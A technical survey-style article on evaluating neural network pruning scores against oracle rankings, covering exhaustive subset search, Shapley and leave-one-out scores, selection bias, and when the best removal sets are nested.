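# Oracle rankings for evaluating importance scores when the pruning budget is unknown

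## Pruning, importance scores and what "oracle" means

Neural network pruning means deleting parts of a trained network so that it runs faster or takes up less memory. Researchers usually give every part a number, called its importance score, and delete the parts with the lowest scores. In a very small network, they can try every combination of deletions and find the best one of each size. These combinations show how well any single ordering of the parts could do. The ordering that does best is called the oracle ranking. Researchers can compare importance scores with it because no score can produce a better ordering for that network.

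A *unit* is any part that can be deleted, such as a single neuron. In convolutional networks, which are commonly used for image recognition, a unit is usually a channel, one of the parallel feature maps that a layer computes. In language models, it may be an attention head or a whole layer. *RAZOR* (2026) scores experts, the alternative sub-networks to which some language models route each word or word fragment. When the aim is to explain a single prediction, the units are the input features.

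Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, explain that removing a neuron deletes the row of weights that feeds it and the weights that the next layer applies to its output. Removing a channel deletes its filter and the matching slices of the next layer. Both shrink the tables of weights, so the network needs less arithmetic. Researchers can measure the damage without rebuilding the network. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, attach a switch to each channel that multiplies its output by 1 or 0.

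The damage itself is the removal loss. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ units in a layer, and let $v(S)$ be the network's performance, for instance its accuracy on held-out examples, when only the units in $S$ remain. The removal loss of a set $R$ is then

$$D(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R).$$

It can be negative, because some units do harm. Unless a study says otherwise, researchers measure it with no retraining after the removal.

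### Ranking first, choosing the budget later

The budget, $K$, is the number of units to remove, and it is often unknown when the units are scored. *Towards Efficient Model Compression via Learned Global Ranking* (2019) explains that developers of robots, drones and consumer applications find it hard to fix a target size in advance, so they look for an acceptable compromise between speed and accuracy by trial and error. The paper proposes learning one ranking of all the filters in a network and removing the lowest-ranked ones first, which yields smaller networks of different sizes. Producing seven versions of an image classifier this way was two to three times faster than with earlier methods.

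Recent methods use the same arrangement. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) computes its scores once and meets a new target by changing a single setting. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) ranks the layers of a language model by the error that removing them causes, and trains a 12-billion-parameter network from which users can extract 9- and 6-billion-parameter versions without further training. *FlexMoE* (2026) orders the channels inside each expert by importance and cuts at different points for different budgets.

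To prune $K$ units with a ranking, we sort the units from least to most important and remove the first $K$, called a prefix of the ranking. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a study of driving models that combine vision and language, applies this rule separately within each layer. With the ranking 4, 1, 3, 2, a budget of one removes {4}, a budget of two removes {4, 1}, and a budget of three removes {4, 1, 3}. These sets are *nested*, meaning that each contains the one before it. A unit removed at a small budget is therefore also removed at every larger one, even if removing a different set would be better there. Plotting performance against $K$ gives the ranking's removal curve.

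### Four scores that recur

Any procedure that produces one number per unit, an attribution method, can supply the ranking. The cheapest is magnitude, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights:

$$m_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}|.$$

The idea is that small weights pass on little signal. The score needs no data, which is also its weakness. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the right answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Input A alone was enough to solve the task, but the weights still followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others hardly changed it.

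That test, switching off one unit and seeing what breaks, is the leave-one-out score:

$$\ell_i = D(\{i\}) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

It needs a separate evaluation of the network for every unit. The first-order Taylor score estimates the same quantity from slopes. Write $z_i$ for the unit's output and $E$ for the network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Setting $z_i$ to zero changes $E$ by roughly $-\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i} z_i$, and Molchanov and colleagues take the size of that change:

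$$t_i = \left|\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i}\, z_i\right|,$$

averaged over examples. A unit scores highly when its output is large and the loss is sensitive to it. Training software computes these gradients anyway, so all the units get their scores at little extra cost. Mozer and Smolensky had already used nearly the same estimate. They imagined a dial on each unit, set to 1, and took the slope of the error as the dial turns down; the chain rule makes that slope the same product, with its sign kept.

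The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Imagine adding the units to an empty layer one at a time, in every possible order. A unit's Shapley value is the average improvement at the moment it joins:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, work through a layer of three units. The network is 90% accurate with all three and 10% accurate with none. Across the six possible orders of adding the units, unit 1 adds 45, 45, 15, 35, 5 and 5 percentage points, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. Its leave-one-out score is 5, the amount it adds in the two orders where it joins last. Leave-one-out measures a unit's contribution only when every other unit is present, which is just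 one of the situations the Shapley value averages over. A unit will therefore get a low leave-one-out score if another unit can substitute for it.

Computing the exact average is impractical for large layers. Adamczewski and colleagues estimate that a layer of 64 channels would require $10^{89}$ operations, the number of possible orders of the channels. There are far fewer distinct subsets, $2^{64}$ or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, but still too many to evaluate. Ancona and colleagues place the practical limit for exact values at 15 to 20 units. Beyond that, researchers average over a random sample of orders.

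Ancona and colleagues also offer a network small enough to check by hand. Four hidden units compute the larger of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary uniformly between 0 and 10:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12\max(0,x_2-x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0,x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0,x_1+x_2) + 0.$$

Units A, B and C supply the first three terms. Unit D has an outgoing weight of zero and contributes nothing. Magnitude fails to single out D because it doesn't depend on anything after the layer. The Taylor score also fails, because the network makes no errors, so every gradient of the squared error is zero and all four units score zero. With mean squared error as the loss, the other two scores can be computed with elementary integrals.

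| Unit | First-order Taylor | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| B | 0 | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| C | 0 | 29.17 | 37.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 50, the full error of a network with no units left. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 33.33 because they omit the extra error from removing units together. For example, removing both A and C raises the error by 39.58, which is 8.33 more than the sum of their separate scores. The Shapley value splits that extra error equally between A and C. The two columns are still interchangeable for pruning this network, because a ranking uses only the order of the scores and both columns put D first for removal, then A or B, and C last.

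### What papers mean by "oracle"

An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary source of correct answers. Pruning papers use the word for answers to quite different questions.

For Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, the question is which set to remove at one fixed budget. Oracle pruning, as they define it, picks the set of weights whose removal raises the training loss least. Stated for units, the answer is

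$$O_K = \arg\min_{R \subseteq N,\; |R| = K} D(R),$$

the oracle subset of size $K$. Finding it directly means trying every set of that size. It has no order inside it and carries no promise about any other budget. Nor does it promise anything about the network after retraining, where Feng and colleagues found that the advantage largely disappears in modern networks.

Feng and colleagues trace the idea to Mozer and Smolensky and to *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, both from around 1990. Neither paper uses the word "oracle", and only the second states the goal of finding the best subset. Mozer and Smolensky remove the least relevant unit, retrain, score the rest again and repeat, without ever comparing sets. They leave open the "crucial question of how much to trim". Le Cun and colleagues state the best-subset goal for individual weights but immediately call it "practically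 insoluble". They instead assume that the effect of deleting several weights equals the sum of the separate effects, which reduces the problem to sorting. Their score for a weight $u_k$ is $\tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. On a digit-reading network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, the predicted error matched the real one for about the first 800 deletions, then diverged from it, partly because the neglected interactions between weights began to matter.

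Molchanov and colleagues do use it, in 2016, for the leave-one-out ranking. They begin with the best-subset problem and observe that VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 4,224 channels, would require $2^{4224}$ evaluations. They settle for removing one channel at a time, and the exact leave-one-out measurement is the "oracle" for that procedure. It then became their reference for cheaper scores. They adapted VGG-16 to tell apart 200 species of birds, removed each channel in turn, and ranked the channels by the absolute change in loss. To compare this ranking with another they used Spearman's rank correlation,

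$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a unit's positions in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders −1 and unrelated ones about 0.

Within layers, the Taylor score averaged 0.73, the Optimal Brain Damage score 0.59 and magnitude 0.27. Taylor's lead over magnitude was much smaller on AlexNet, an older classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, where Taylor reached 0.58 and magnitude 0.57. Comparisons across layers depended heavily on scaling. Across all of VGG-16, the raw Taylor score reached only 0.14, but rescaling the scores within each layer raised this to 0.73.

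These correlations measure how closely a score that takes little compute matches leave-one-out. They don't show whether leave-one-out is itself a good order for removing many units, and the same experiments give a reason to doubt it. Molchanov and colleagues pruned VGG-16 twice from one set of measurements, ranking channels first by the signed change in loss and then by its absolute value. The absolute ranking kept accuracy higher, even though the signed ranking starts with the channels whose removal improves the network. Both rankings could be called an "oracle", so an oracle ranking is not necessarily an upper bound on how well other rankings can do.

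*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) uses "oracle" in three senses. The first is the combinatorial oracle, found by searching all subsets of a 16-filter layer. The second is the greedy oracle, which removes the least damaging filter, measures the remaining ones again, and repeats. The two performed about equally well for small numbers of removals, so the paper then uses "Oracle" for the greedy version. Later, for ImageNet networks, the reference is leave-one-out on the intact network, with which the paper's own Taylor score correlates above 0.93. The distinction matters because on ResNet-18, another image classifier, rankings computed once and never updated did clearly worse than the remeasured oracle.

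Adamczewski and colleagues inherit some of this confusion. They use "oracle pruning" for the performance of whole groups of units and credit the 2019 paper, where the term mostly means something else. Their own contribution is the oracle ranking, the fixed order whose prefixes overlap most with the oracle subsets of several sizes. They look for a single order because they assume that $K$ is unknown. If the best single unit to remove is unit 5 and the best pair is {2, 7}, no ranking can match both. The oracle ranking is the best available compromise, but only for a stated range of budgets and a stated measure of success.

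*CLAA* (2026), which speeds up language models by discarding parts of the prompt, has since used the same phrase. It uses the answer to help rank the prompt's words and word fragments, calls the result an oracle ranking, and treats it as an empirical upper bound no matter how much of the prompt is discarded.

### Why a score needs an upper bound

Overlap between two sets is commonly measured by the Jaccard index, the number of units they share divided by the number in either. {5, 2} and {2, 7} share one unit out of three, so their index is 1/3. Suppose an attribution method's prefixes average 0.4 against the oracle subsets. Whether that is a good result depends on the highest average a single ranking could reach. If that ceiling is 0.45, the method is close to the best a fixed order can do, and doing much better would require abandoning the use of one ranking for all budgets. If the ceiling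 is 1, the method achieves less than half of the possible overlap. Adamczewski and colleagues report ceilings from 0.6 to 1, depending on the task.

The maximum correlation with leave-one-out is always 1, but a method that reaches it has only reproduced the leave-one-out order, along with any faults that order has.

The same question arises when researchers measure damage instead of overlap. The regret of a ranking at budget $K$ is the removal loss of its prefix minus that of the oracle subset $O_K$. A regret of two percentage points of accuracy may come from a poor score, or it may be the lowest that any fixed order could achieve over the chosen range of budgets.

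## Finding the best subset of each size by exhaustive search

To find the oracle subsets of a small network, researchers remove every possible set of units, measure how well the remaining network performs each time, and record the least damaging set of each size. The number of sets doubles with each added unit. The results hold only for the network, data and removal method used in the search.

### A four-unit example

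Suppose a layer has four units, a, b, c and d, and we measure removal loss in percentage points of accuracy. Removing a lowers accuracy by 2 points, and removing d lowers it by 20. Units b and c partly cancel, because c subtracts most of what b adds to the next layer's input. Removing either one alone leaves the other uncorrected and lowers accuracy by 5 points, while removing both lowers it by only 1. The losses from a, from d and from the pair b and c add up, so removing a, b and d lowers accuracy by 2 + 5 + 20 = 27 points.

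Each unit either stays or goes, so there are $2^4 = 16$ sets to measure.

| Budget | Removal loss of every set of that size | Oracle subset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing removed: 0 | the empty set |
| 1 | {a}: 2, {b}: 5, {c}: 5, {d}: 20 | {a} |
| 2 | {b, c}: 1, {a, b}: 7, {a, c}: 7, {a, d}: 22, {b, d}: 25, {c, d}: 25 | {b, c} |
| 3 | {a, b, c}: 3, {b, c, d}: 21, {a, b, d}: 27, {a, c, d}: 27 | {a, b, c} |
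| 4 | {a, b, c, d}: 23 | {a, b, c, d} |

Removing b and c together does less damage than removing any single unit, so the smallest achievable loss can fall as the budget grows. Leave-one-out scores don't capture this. They rank a first for removal and tie b and c, so at a budget of two they select a and either b or c, which does 7 points of damage instead of 1. The best pair, {b, c}, also excludes a, the best single unit to remove, so the oracle subsets are not nested.

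### What to settle before the search

Grouping units leaves fewer subsets to search. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, looked for the best layers to remove from four language models. They grouped neighbouring layers in pairs, which turned the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B into 16 units. Removing 12 layers then meant choosing 6 of the 16 pairs, which reduced the number of possible subsets from 225,792,840 to 8,008, but the search can't find any solution that splits a pair.

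The next decision is how to remove a unit. Zero ablation sets its output to 0, mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input drawn at random. Zero ablation gives the same result as deleting a channel and its connections. A smaller network can usually reproduce mean ablation too, because the next layer's biases can absorb a constant input. Resample ablation has no equivalent smaller network, so it suits studies that aim to explain the original network.

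These methods can disagree about which units matter. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage. Overwriting an output deletes information about the input, and the replacement value can also disrupt the rest of the network, for instance by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce the second effect, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model must identify who received an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling, so most of the damage under these three common methods came from the replacement value.

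The ablation method also changed the order of the components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from a more careful replacement, which uses the component's output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant.

Neither zero ablation nor mean ablation is always less damaging. In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the opposite for transformers, the design behind most language models. Zero ablation was so destructive that more components had to be kept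 to preserve performance. The paper attributes this to the way all the components of a transformer read from and add to one shared signal. Deleting even an irrelevant component's usual contribution can shift that signal outside the range that later components received in training. Repeating the measurements with a second method is a sensible precaution. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed groups of components from five language models by zero ablation, and their conclusions held when they switched to mean ablation.

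If the pruned network will be repaired, the search should compare subsets after the repair. Su and colleagues tested a repair that needs no retraining and replaces each run of adjacent missing layers with a linear map fitted to the original model's activations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better and was 13.7 for the intact Llama model. With six pairs removed, the best set without the repair had a perplexity of 84.2, which the repair lowered to 44.1. A different set was best with the repair, at 35.1. The best sets of four or more pairs found without the repair all consisted of two or three separate runs of layers, whereas those found with it were a single block or a block plus one other run.

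Studies also differ in how they measure performance. Adamczewski and colleagues use accuracy on a validation set, Feng and colleagues use the loss on the training set, and Su and colleagues use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or word fragment). The choice of measure can change which set ranks best. In 10 of 14 comparisons by Su and colleagues, the set with the lowest perplexity also had the highest accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, or was within one standard error of the highest. In the other four, a different set was 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate.

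Molchanov and colleagues (2016) stated the best-subset problem as minimising the absolute change in loss, which counts an improvement as damage. Taking absolute values helped when they ranked channels by their separate effects. An exhaustive search measures the effect of removing the whole set directly, so the signed removal loss, which favours sets whose removal improves performance, is the better choice.

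Finally, the data should resemble the work that the pruned network will do. When Su and colleagues used a non-exhaustive search to remove 15 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, choosing the layers using exam questions gave 53.3% accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. No method that used other data exceeded 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Counting the subsets

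For $n$ units and budgets from 1 to $M$, the search needs

$$\sum_{K=1}^{M} \binom{n}{K}$$

evaluations of the network, where $\binom{n}{K}$ is the number of ways to choose $K$ units from $n$. Limiting the range of budgets saves a great deal of work in larger layers.

| Units | Subsets of every size | Subsets of sizes 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 637 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 6,884 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,699 |
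| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 174,436 |
| 64 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 8,303,632 |

These counts explain why Adamczewski and colleagues have oracle subsets but no exact Shapley values for the larger of the two layers they test. They compare importance scores with oracle subsets of sizes 1 to 5 in a small digit-recognition network, using one layer with 10 units and one with 20. Finding the best sets of up to five units to remove from the 20-unit layer takes 21,699 evaluations. An exact Shapley value averages over groups of every size, so it requires the performance of all 1,048,576 subsets. If each evaluation took a tenth of a second, the oracle subsets would take 36 minutes and the Shapley values 29 hours.

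Searches of this scale are practical. In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues searched all 65,536 subsets of their 16-filter layer for each of 30 random seeds, almost two million evaluations in total. They averaged the lowest losses across seeds. Averaging the oracle subsets would make little sense if each seed produced a separately trained network, because filter 3 in one network may not serve the same function as filter 3 in another. Su and colleagues evaluated every set of up to six layer pairs, or up to four in their largest model. Including a smaller search over single layers, they evaluated about 53,000 pruned models.

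Searching several layers at once multiplies the number of combinations. Feng and colleagues used a network with ten units per layer, so there are 252 ways to remove half of one layer, $252^2 = 63{,}504$ ways to remove half of each of two layers, and about 16 million ways for three. Only their single-layer results can come from a complete search, although they describe their pruning of this network as exhaustive. They retrained each pruned network, and the whole study trained only about 37,000 models, so their results for two and three layers must come from a sample of the combinations.

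### Keeping the best units and removing the worst

Some studies look for the best units to keep rather than to remove. Both tasks use the same measurements, because the set with the smallest removal loss leaves the best-performing remainder. The best $K$ units to keep are therefore those left after removing the best $n-K$. In the four-unit example, the best pair to keep is {a, d}, because the best pair to remove is {b, c}. The best single unit to keep is d, because the best three to remove are a, b and c.

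Adamczewski and colleagues report a "keep" test and a "remove" test, each for one to five units. In the 10-unit layer, keeping one to five units means removing five to nine, so the two tests together cover every budget from 1 to 9. They overlap at five, where the best half to keep is the complement of the best half to remove. In the 20-unit layer, the tests cover removing 1 to 5 units and 15 to 19 units. Neither test covers budgets from 6 to 14, which contain about 96% of all subsets and include the common target of removing half a layer. Good results on both tests are therefore evidence about very light and very heavy pruning of that layer.

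### Why the winning subset looks better than it is

Every measured removal loss is an estimate from a limited number of examples. Some estimates come out too low by chance, and choosing the smallest of thousands favours those lucky cases. Write $\hat D(R)$ for the estimate and suppose that it is correct on average for each fixed set. The smallest estimate can never exceed the estimate for the true oracle subset $O_K$, so on average

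$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{|R|=K} \hat D(R)\Bigr] \le D(O_K).$$

The bias grows with the number of candidates. A 20-unit layer has 15,504 subsets of size five. If they all had the same true loss, and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the lowest estimate would fall about 4 points below the truth on average. The bias is usually smaller in real searches because researchers test all the subsets on the same examples, so their errors tend to be correlated, and because many subsets have true losses too high for estimation error to make them look best.

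The remedy is to split the data before the search. We choose the subset with the lowest loss on split A, call it $\hat O_K$, and then measure its loss again on split B. Split B had no influence on the choice, so the second measurement is correct on average for the chosen subset. That subset may not be the true best, which means that its loss can only be equal to or higher than that of $O_K$. The true minimum therefore lies between the two averages:

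$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat D_A(\hat O_K)\bigr] \le D(O_K) \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat D_B(\hat O_K)\bigr].$$

Suppose that in the four-unit example, split A is small and gives losses of 3, 1, 6 and 19 for removing a, b, c and d. We would choose b and believe that its loss is 1 point. On split B, its measured loss would be close to its true value of 5. The smallest true loss is 2, for removing a.

Su and colleagues follow this practice, choosing layers on 16 passages of 256 tokens and reporting perplexity on 16 others. Li and Subramani identify important components on 1,000 examples and measure the effect of removing them on 200 different ones. Splitting the data keeps the reported loss from being biased low, but it can't correct a wrong choice of subset. Sixteen passages are a small sample, so different text might change which subset is chosen when the leading ones have similar losses. A ranking's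 prefix may also do less damage on split B than the recorded oracle subset, which gives the ranking a negative regret even if the calculation is correct.

### Ties and near-ties

Subsets tie or nearly tie more often when they are scored by accuracy, because accuracy takes so few values. On 1,000 test images, a network can get from 0 to 1,000 answers right, so there are only 1,001 possible scores for the 15,504 subsets of size five, an average of at least 15 subsets per score. Ties for first place are likely when a layer has redundant units, since removing any of many different sets then changes few of the network's answers.

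Cross-entropy loss separates most of these ties. For each example it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the network assigns the correct one a probability of 0.99 after one removal and 0.51 after another. Both networks are right, so they have the same accuracy on this example, but their cross-entropy losses are 0.01 and 0.67. However, one confident mistake can add more to the total loss than many correct answers. An example whose correct answer is assigned a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, so the subset with the lowest cross-entropy need not be the most accurate.

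Ties matter because a benchmark that stores one winner per size can reward or punish a ranking arbitrarily. If {1, 2} and {3, 4} do equally little damage, a ranking that removes units 1 and 2 first has a Jaccard index of 1 with one winner and 0 with the other. Researchers should therefore record every subset whose loss is too close to the minimum to tell apart. For each example $j$, let $\delta_j$ be the loss after removing $R$ minus the loss after removing the winner. With $m$ independent examples, the standard error of the average difference is

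$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_\delta}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $s_\delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Comparing the subsets example by example cancels the variation that comes from some examples being harder than others. A reasonable working rule is to list every subset within two standard errors of the winner, although with thousands of comparisons it will sometimes miss the true best.

This calculation requires the results for each example as well as the averages. Su and colleagues stored the loss of every subset on every passage, which also lets them test new search methods against the exact optimum without running the models again. In the four-unit example, removing a beats removing b or c by 3 points. If the standard error of each difference were 2 points, all three units would go on the list for a budget of one. At a budget of two, {b, c} would still be the only pair on the list,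 because it is 6 points ahead of the next pair.

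## Why one ranking cannot match the best subset at every size

An exhaustive search gives a separate oracle subset for each budget, and these subsets may have nothing in common. In a ranking, however, each prefix contains all the shorter ones, so a ranking can match the best subset at every budget only if each best subset contains all the smaller ones. Otherwise, pruning by any ranking does more damage than necessary at some budget.

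### The nesting condition

Some ranking achieves the smallest possible removal loss at every budget from 1 to $M$ exactly when we can choose one oracle subset of each size so that

$$O_1 \subset O_2 \subset \dots \subset O_M.$$

If a ranking achieves the smallest loss at every budget, its prefixes are oracle subsets, and prefixes are always nested. Conversely, if the chosen oracle subsets are nested, each one contains exactly one unit that the previous one lacks. We can then build a ranking by placing the unit in $O_1$ first, then the unit that $O_2$ adds, and so on up to $O_M$, followed by the remaining units in any order. The first $K$ units of this ranking are $O_K$.

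The same argument applies when the budgets have gaps between them. If a developer will only remove 2, 5 or 10 units, only those three oracle subsets have to nest, and the three units that $O_5$ adds to $O_2$ can be ranked in any order.

When subsets tie for best, comparing each budget only with the next can miss that no ranking matches them all. Suppose {1} is the best single unit to remove, {1, 2} and {3, 4} tie as the best pair, and {3, 4, 5} is the best set of three. The best single unit is in {1, 2}, but only {3, 4} fits inside the best set of three, so no ranking matches all three budgets. To test a table of oracle subsets, we start with the best single units, keep only the best pairs that contain one of them, then keep only the best sets of three that contain one of the remaining pairs, and so on. A perfect ranking exists if any subset remains at the largest budget.

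Adamczewski and colleagues give an example that fails this test, with oracle subsets {5} and {2, 7}. A ranking that starts with unit 5 has Jaccard indices of 1 and at best 1/3, an average of 2/3. A ranking that starts with units 2 and 7 has indices of 0 and 1, an average of 1/2. Starting with unit 5 is better if the two budgets count equally. If the larger budget counts twice as much, the weighted averages are 5/9 and 2/3, so starting with 2 and 7 is better.

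Adamczewski and colleagues write that not knowing $K$ makes the problem "computationally hard", but the search is generally hard for a known budget too. Finding the best 10 of 20 units to remove takes 184,756 evaluations, and finding the best subset of every size takes 1,048,576, less than six times as many. Unlimited computing power would not remove the conflict between {5} and {2, 7}, which appears only after the search has finished. A developer could avoid it by storing a separate list of units for each budget, but would then have to restore unit 5 when moving from the first budget to the second.

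The best sets can be nested over part of the range of sizes. In the 10-unit layer that Adamczewski and colleagues tested, the oracle ranking overlapped perfectly with the best sets of one to five units to remove, so those sets must be nested. For the best sets of one to five units to keep, the highest overlap they report is 0.874. In the 20-unit layer, the highest overlaps they report are 0.74 for removal and 0.6 for keeping.

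### Cancellation and backup

In the four-unit example, the best single unit to remove is a, but the best pair to remove is {b, c}. These subsets are not nested because of cancellation between b and c. Removing c raises accuracy by 4 points once b has been removed.

Nesting can also fail when keeping an extra unit never lowers the layer's value. Suppose a layer has three units, and its value is the number of distinct items the remaining units cover. Unit v covers items 1, 2, 3 and x. Unit w covers 4, 5, 6 and y. Unit u covers 1 to 6.

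| Units removed | Items still covered | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| u | 8 | 0 |
| v | 7 | 1 |
| w | 7 | 1 |
| v and w | 6 | 2 |
| u and v | 4 | 4 |
| u and w | 4 | 4 |

The best single unit to remove is u, because v and w together can do everything it does. But u is the most useful unit on its own, so the best pair to remove is v and w. The importance of u depends on how many other units remain, and a single score can't represent that.

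The leave-one-out scores are 0 for u and 1 for each of v and w, so a leave-one-out ranking removes u first, and the total loss is 0 after one removal and 4 after two. The Shapley values are 3 for u and 2.5 for each of v and w, so a Shapley ranking removes v and w first, and the total loss is 1 after one removal and 2 after two. Leave-one-out is right at a budget of one and the Shapley value at a budget of two. No ranking can be right at both, because the best single component to remove is u and the best pair is v and w.

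This value function has two properties that usually make optimisation easier. It is *monotone*, meaning that keeping more units never lowers the value:

$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; v(S) \le v(T).$$

It is also *submodular*, meaning that a unit adds less when more units are already present. For $S \subseteq T$ and a unit $i$ outside $T$,

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T).$$

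Every function that counts covered items has both properties, because a new unit can only add items that the other units don't cover. Neither property guarantees that the oracle subsets are nested.

### What feature selection had already shown

Statisticians met the same problem in the 1970s when choosing measurements to classify objects. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) gives an example with two equally likely classes and two kinds of measurement, E1 and E2, either of which can be repeated independently. A single E1 measurement gives fewer errors than a single E2 measurement. But when two measurements are allowed, two of type E2 give fewer errors than one of each, which in turn give fewer than two of type E1.

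For example, suppose half of all patients are ill and there are two medical tests for the illness. Test E1 is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. Test E2 never gives a false alarm but misses half of the ill patients.

| Tests used | Error rate of the best diagnosis |
|---|---|
| E1 | 20% |
| E2 | 25% |
| E1 twice | 20% |
| E1 and E2 | 15% |
| E2 twice | 12.5% |

E1 is the best single test, but the best pair doesn't contain it. Repeating E1 doesn't help, because the doctor can only guess when the two results disagree, while repeating E2 halves the number of missed cases. The tests don't duplicate each other, since their errors are independent given whether the patient is ill.

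Three years later, Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) proved a much more general result in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*. Any ordering of the subsets of a set of measurements by error rate can occur in some classification problem with normally distributed measurements, provided that adding measurements never increases the error. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, prove the same for features that take a finite number of values, as long as the ordering contains no ties. Some orderings with ties are impossible.

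Their proof builds the problem directly. With features that are either 0 or 1, it works as follows.

1. The more common class always produces zeros on every feature. The rarer class produces various patterns of zeros and ones.
2. A classifier that sees only the features in $S$ makes a mistake exactly when the object belongs to the rarer class and every feature in $S$ is zero.
3. Go through the subsets from the lowest desired error rate to the highest. For each subset, consider the pattern in which its own features are zero and all the others are one. This pattern adds to the error of that subset and of the smaller subsets inside it, which come later in the list.
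4. Make the pattern likely enough to push the subset's error above that of the previous subset. At the end, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

In this construction a feature "covers" the patterns in which it equals one, and a subset's accuracy is a constant plus the total probability of the patterns it covers. The accuracy is therefore monotone and submodular, like the value in the example with u, v and w. This means submodularity does not restrict which subsets can be best. Whichever subset we pick at each size, some submodular function has exactly those subsets as its optima.

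With four units, there are 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 ways to pick one subset of each size from one to three, and 24 of these are nested. With 10 units, only about one choice in nine billion is nested. The best subsets in a real network aren't random draws, as the perfect overlap in part of the 10-unit layer shows, but each network still needs to be checked for nesting.

The theorem also implies that a search that skips some subsets can miss the best one. Peña and Nilsson point out that for any subset of size $K$ the search doesn't try, there is a problem in which that subset is the best of its size and has a tiny fraction of the error rate of the others.

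### When the best subsets do nest

Nesting always holds when removal losses are additive. If $D(R) = \sum_{i \in R} \ell_i$, the best $K$ units to remove are the $K$ with the smallest leave-one-out scores, so sorting units by those scores gives a perfect ranking. Nesting depends only on how sets of the same size compare, so it also holds after any transformation of $D$ that preserves the order of same-size sets. For example, switching from average loss per token to perplexity leaves the oracle subsets unchanged.

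Greedy selection starts with nothing and adds the unit that helps most at each step. If there are no ties, it finds the best set to keep at every size exactly when those best sets are nested. When they are nested, the best set of size $k$ is the best set of size $k-1$ plus one unit, and greedy selection will find that unit. Conversely, greedy selection always produces nested sets, so if its sets are the best at every size, the best sets are nested. The same is true of removal, because the sets of units left out are also nested.

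Mathematicians have described a broad class of functions for which greedy selection is optimal at every size. Dress and Terhalle (1995), in *Rewarding Maps*, call them well-layered. Goldberg, Høgh and Hollender (2023), in *The Frontier of Intractability for EFX with Two Agents*, give the definition in terms of prices. Attach any price $p_i$ to each unit and subtract the prices of the units kept:

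$$v_p(S) = v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} p_i.$$

The function $v$ is well-layered if greedy selection finds the best set of every size for every choice of prices, which for a network might represent the memory each unit uses. This condition is stronger than nesting, which concerns only the original values. Goldberg and colleagues also define a weaker version that requires greedy selection to succeed without prices, for every smaller collection of units as well as the full one. Additive values with a cap, such as a score that stops rising once the network has enough units, satisfy this weaker version.

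Economists studying markets found the same class and called it gross substitutes. If some goods become more expensive, a buyer still wants the goods they already wanted whose prices haven't changed. Paes Leme shows in *Gross Substitutability* that several fields found this concept independently. The valuated matroids of Dress and Wenzel (*Valuated Matroids*, 1989) are another version, for sets of one fixed size. *Nested Optimal Policies for Set Functions with Applications to Scheduling* gives further conditions under which greedy selection produces nested optima and applies them to scheduling jobs on machines.

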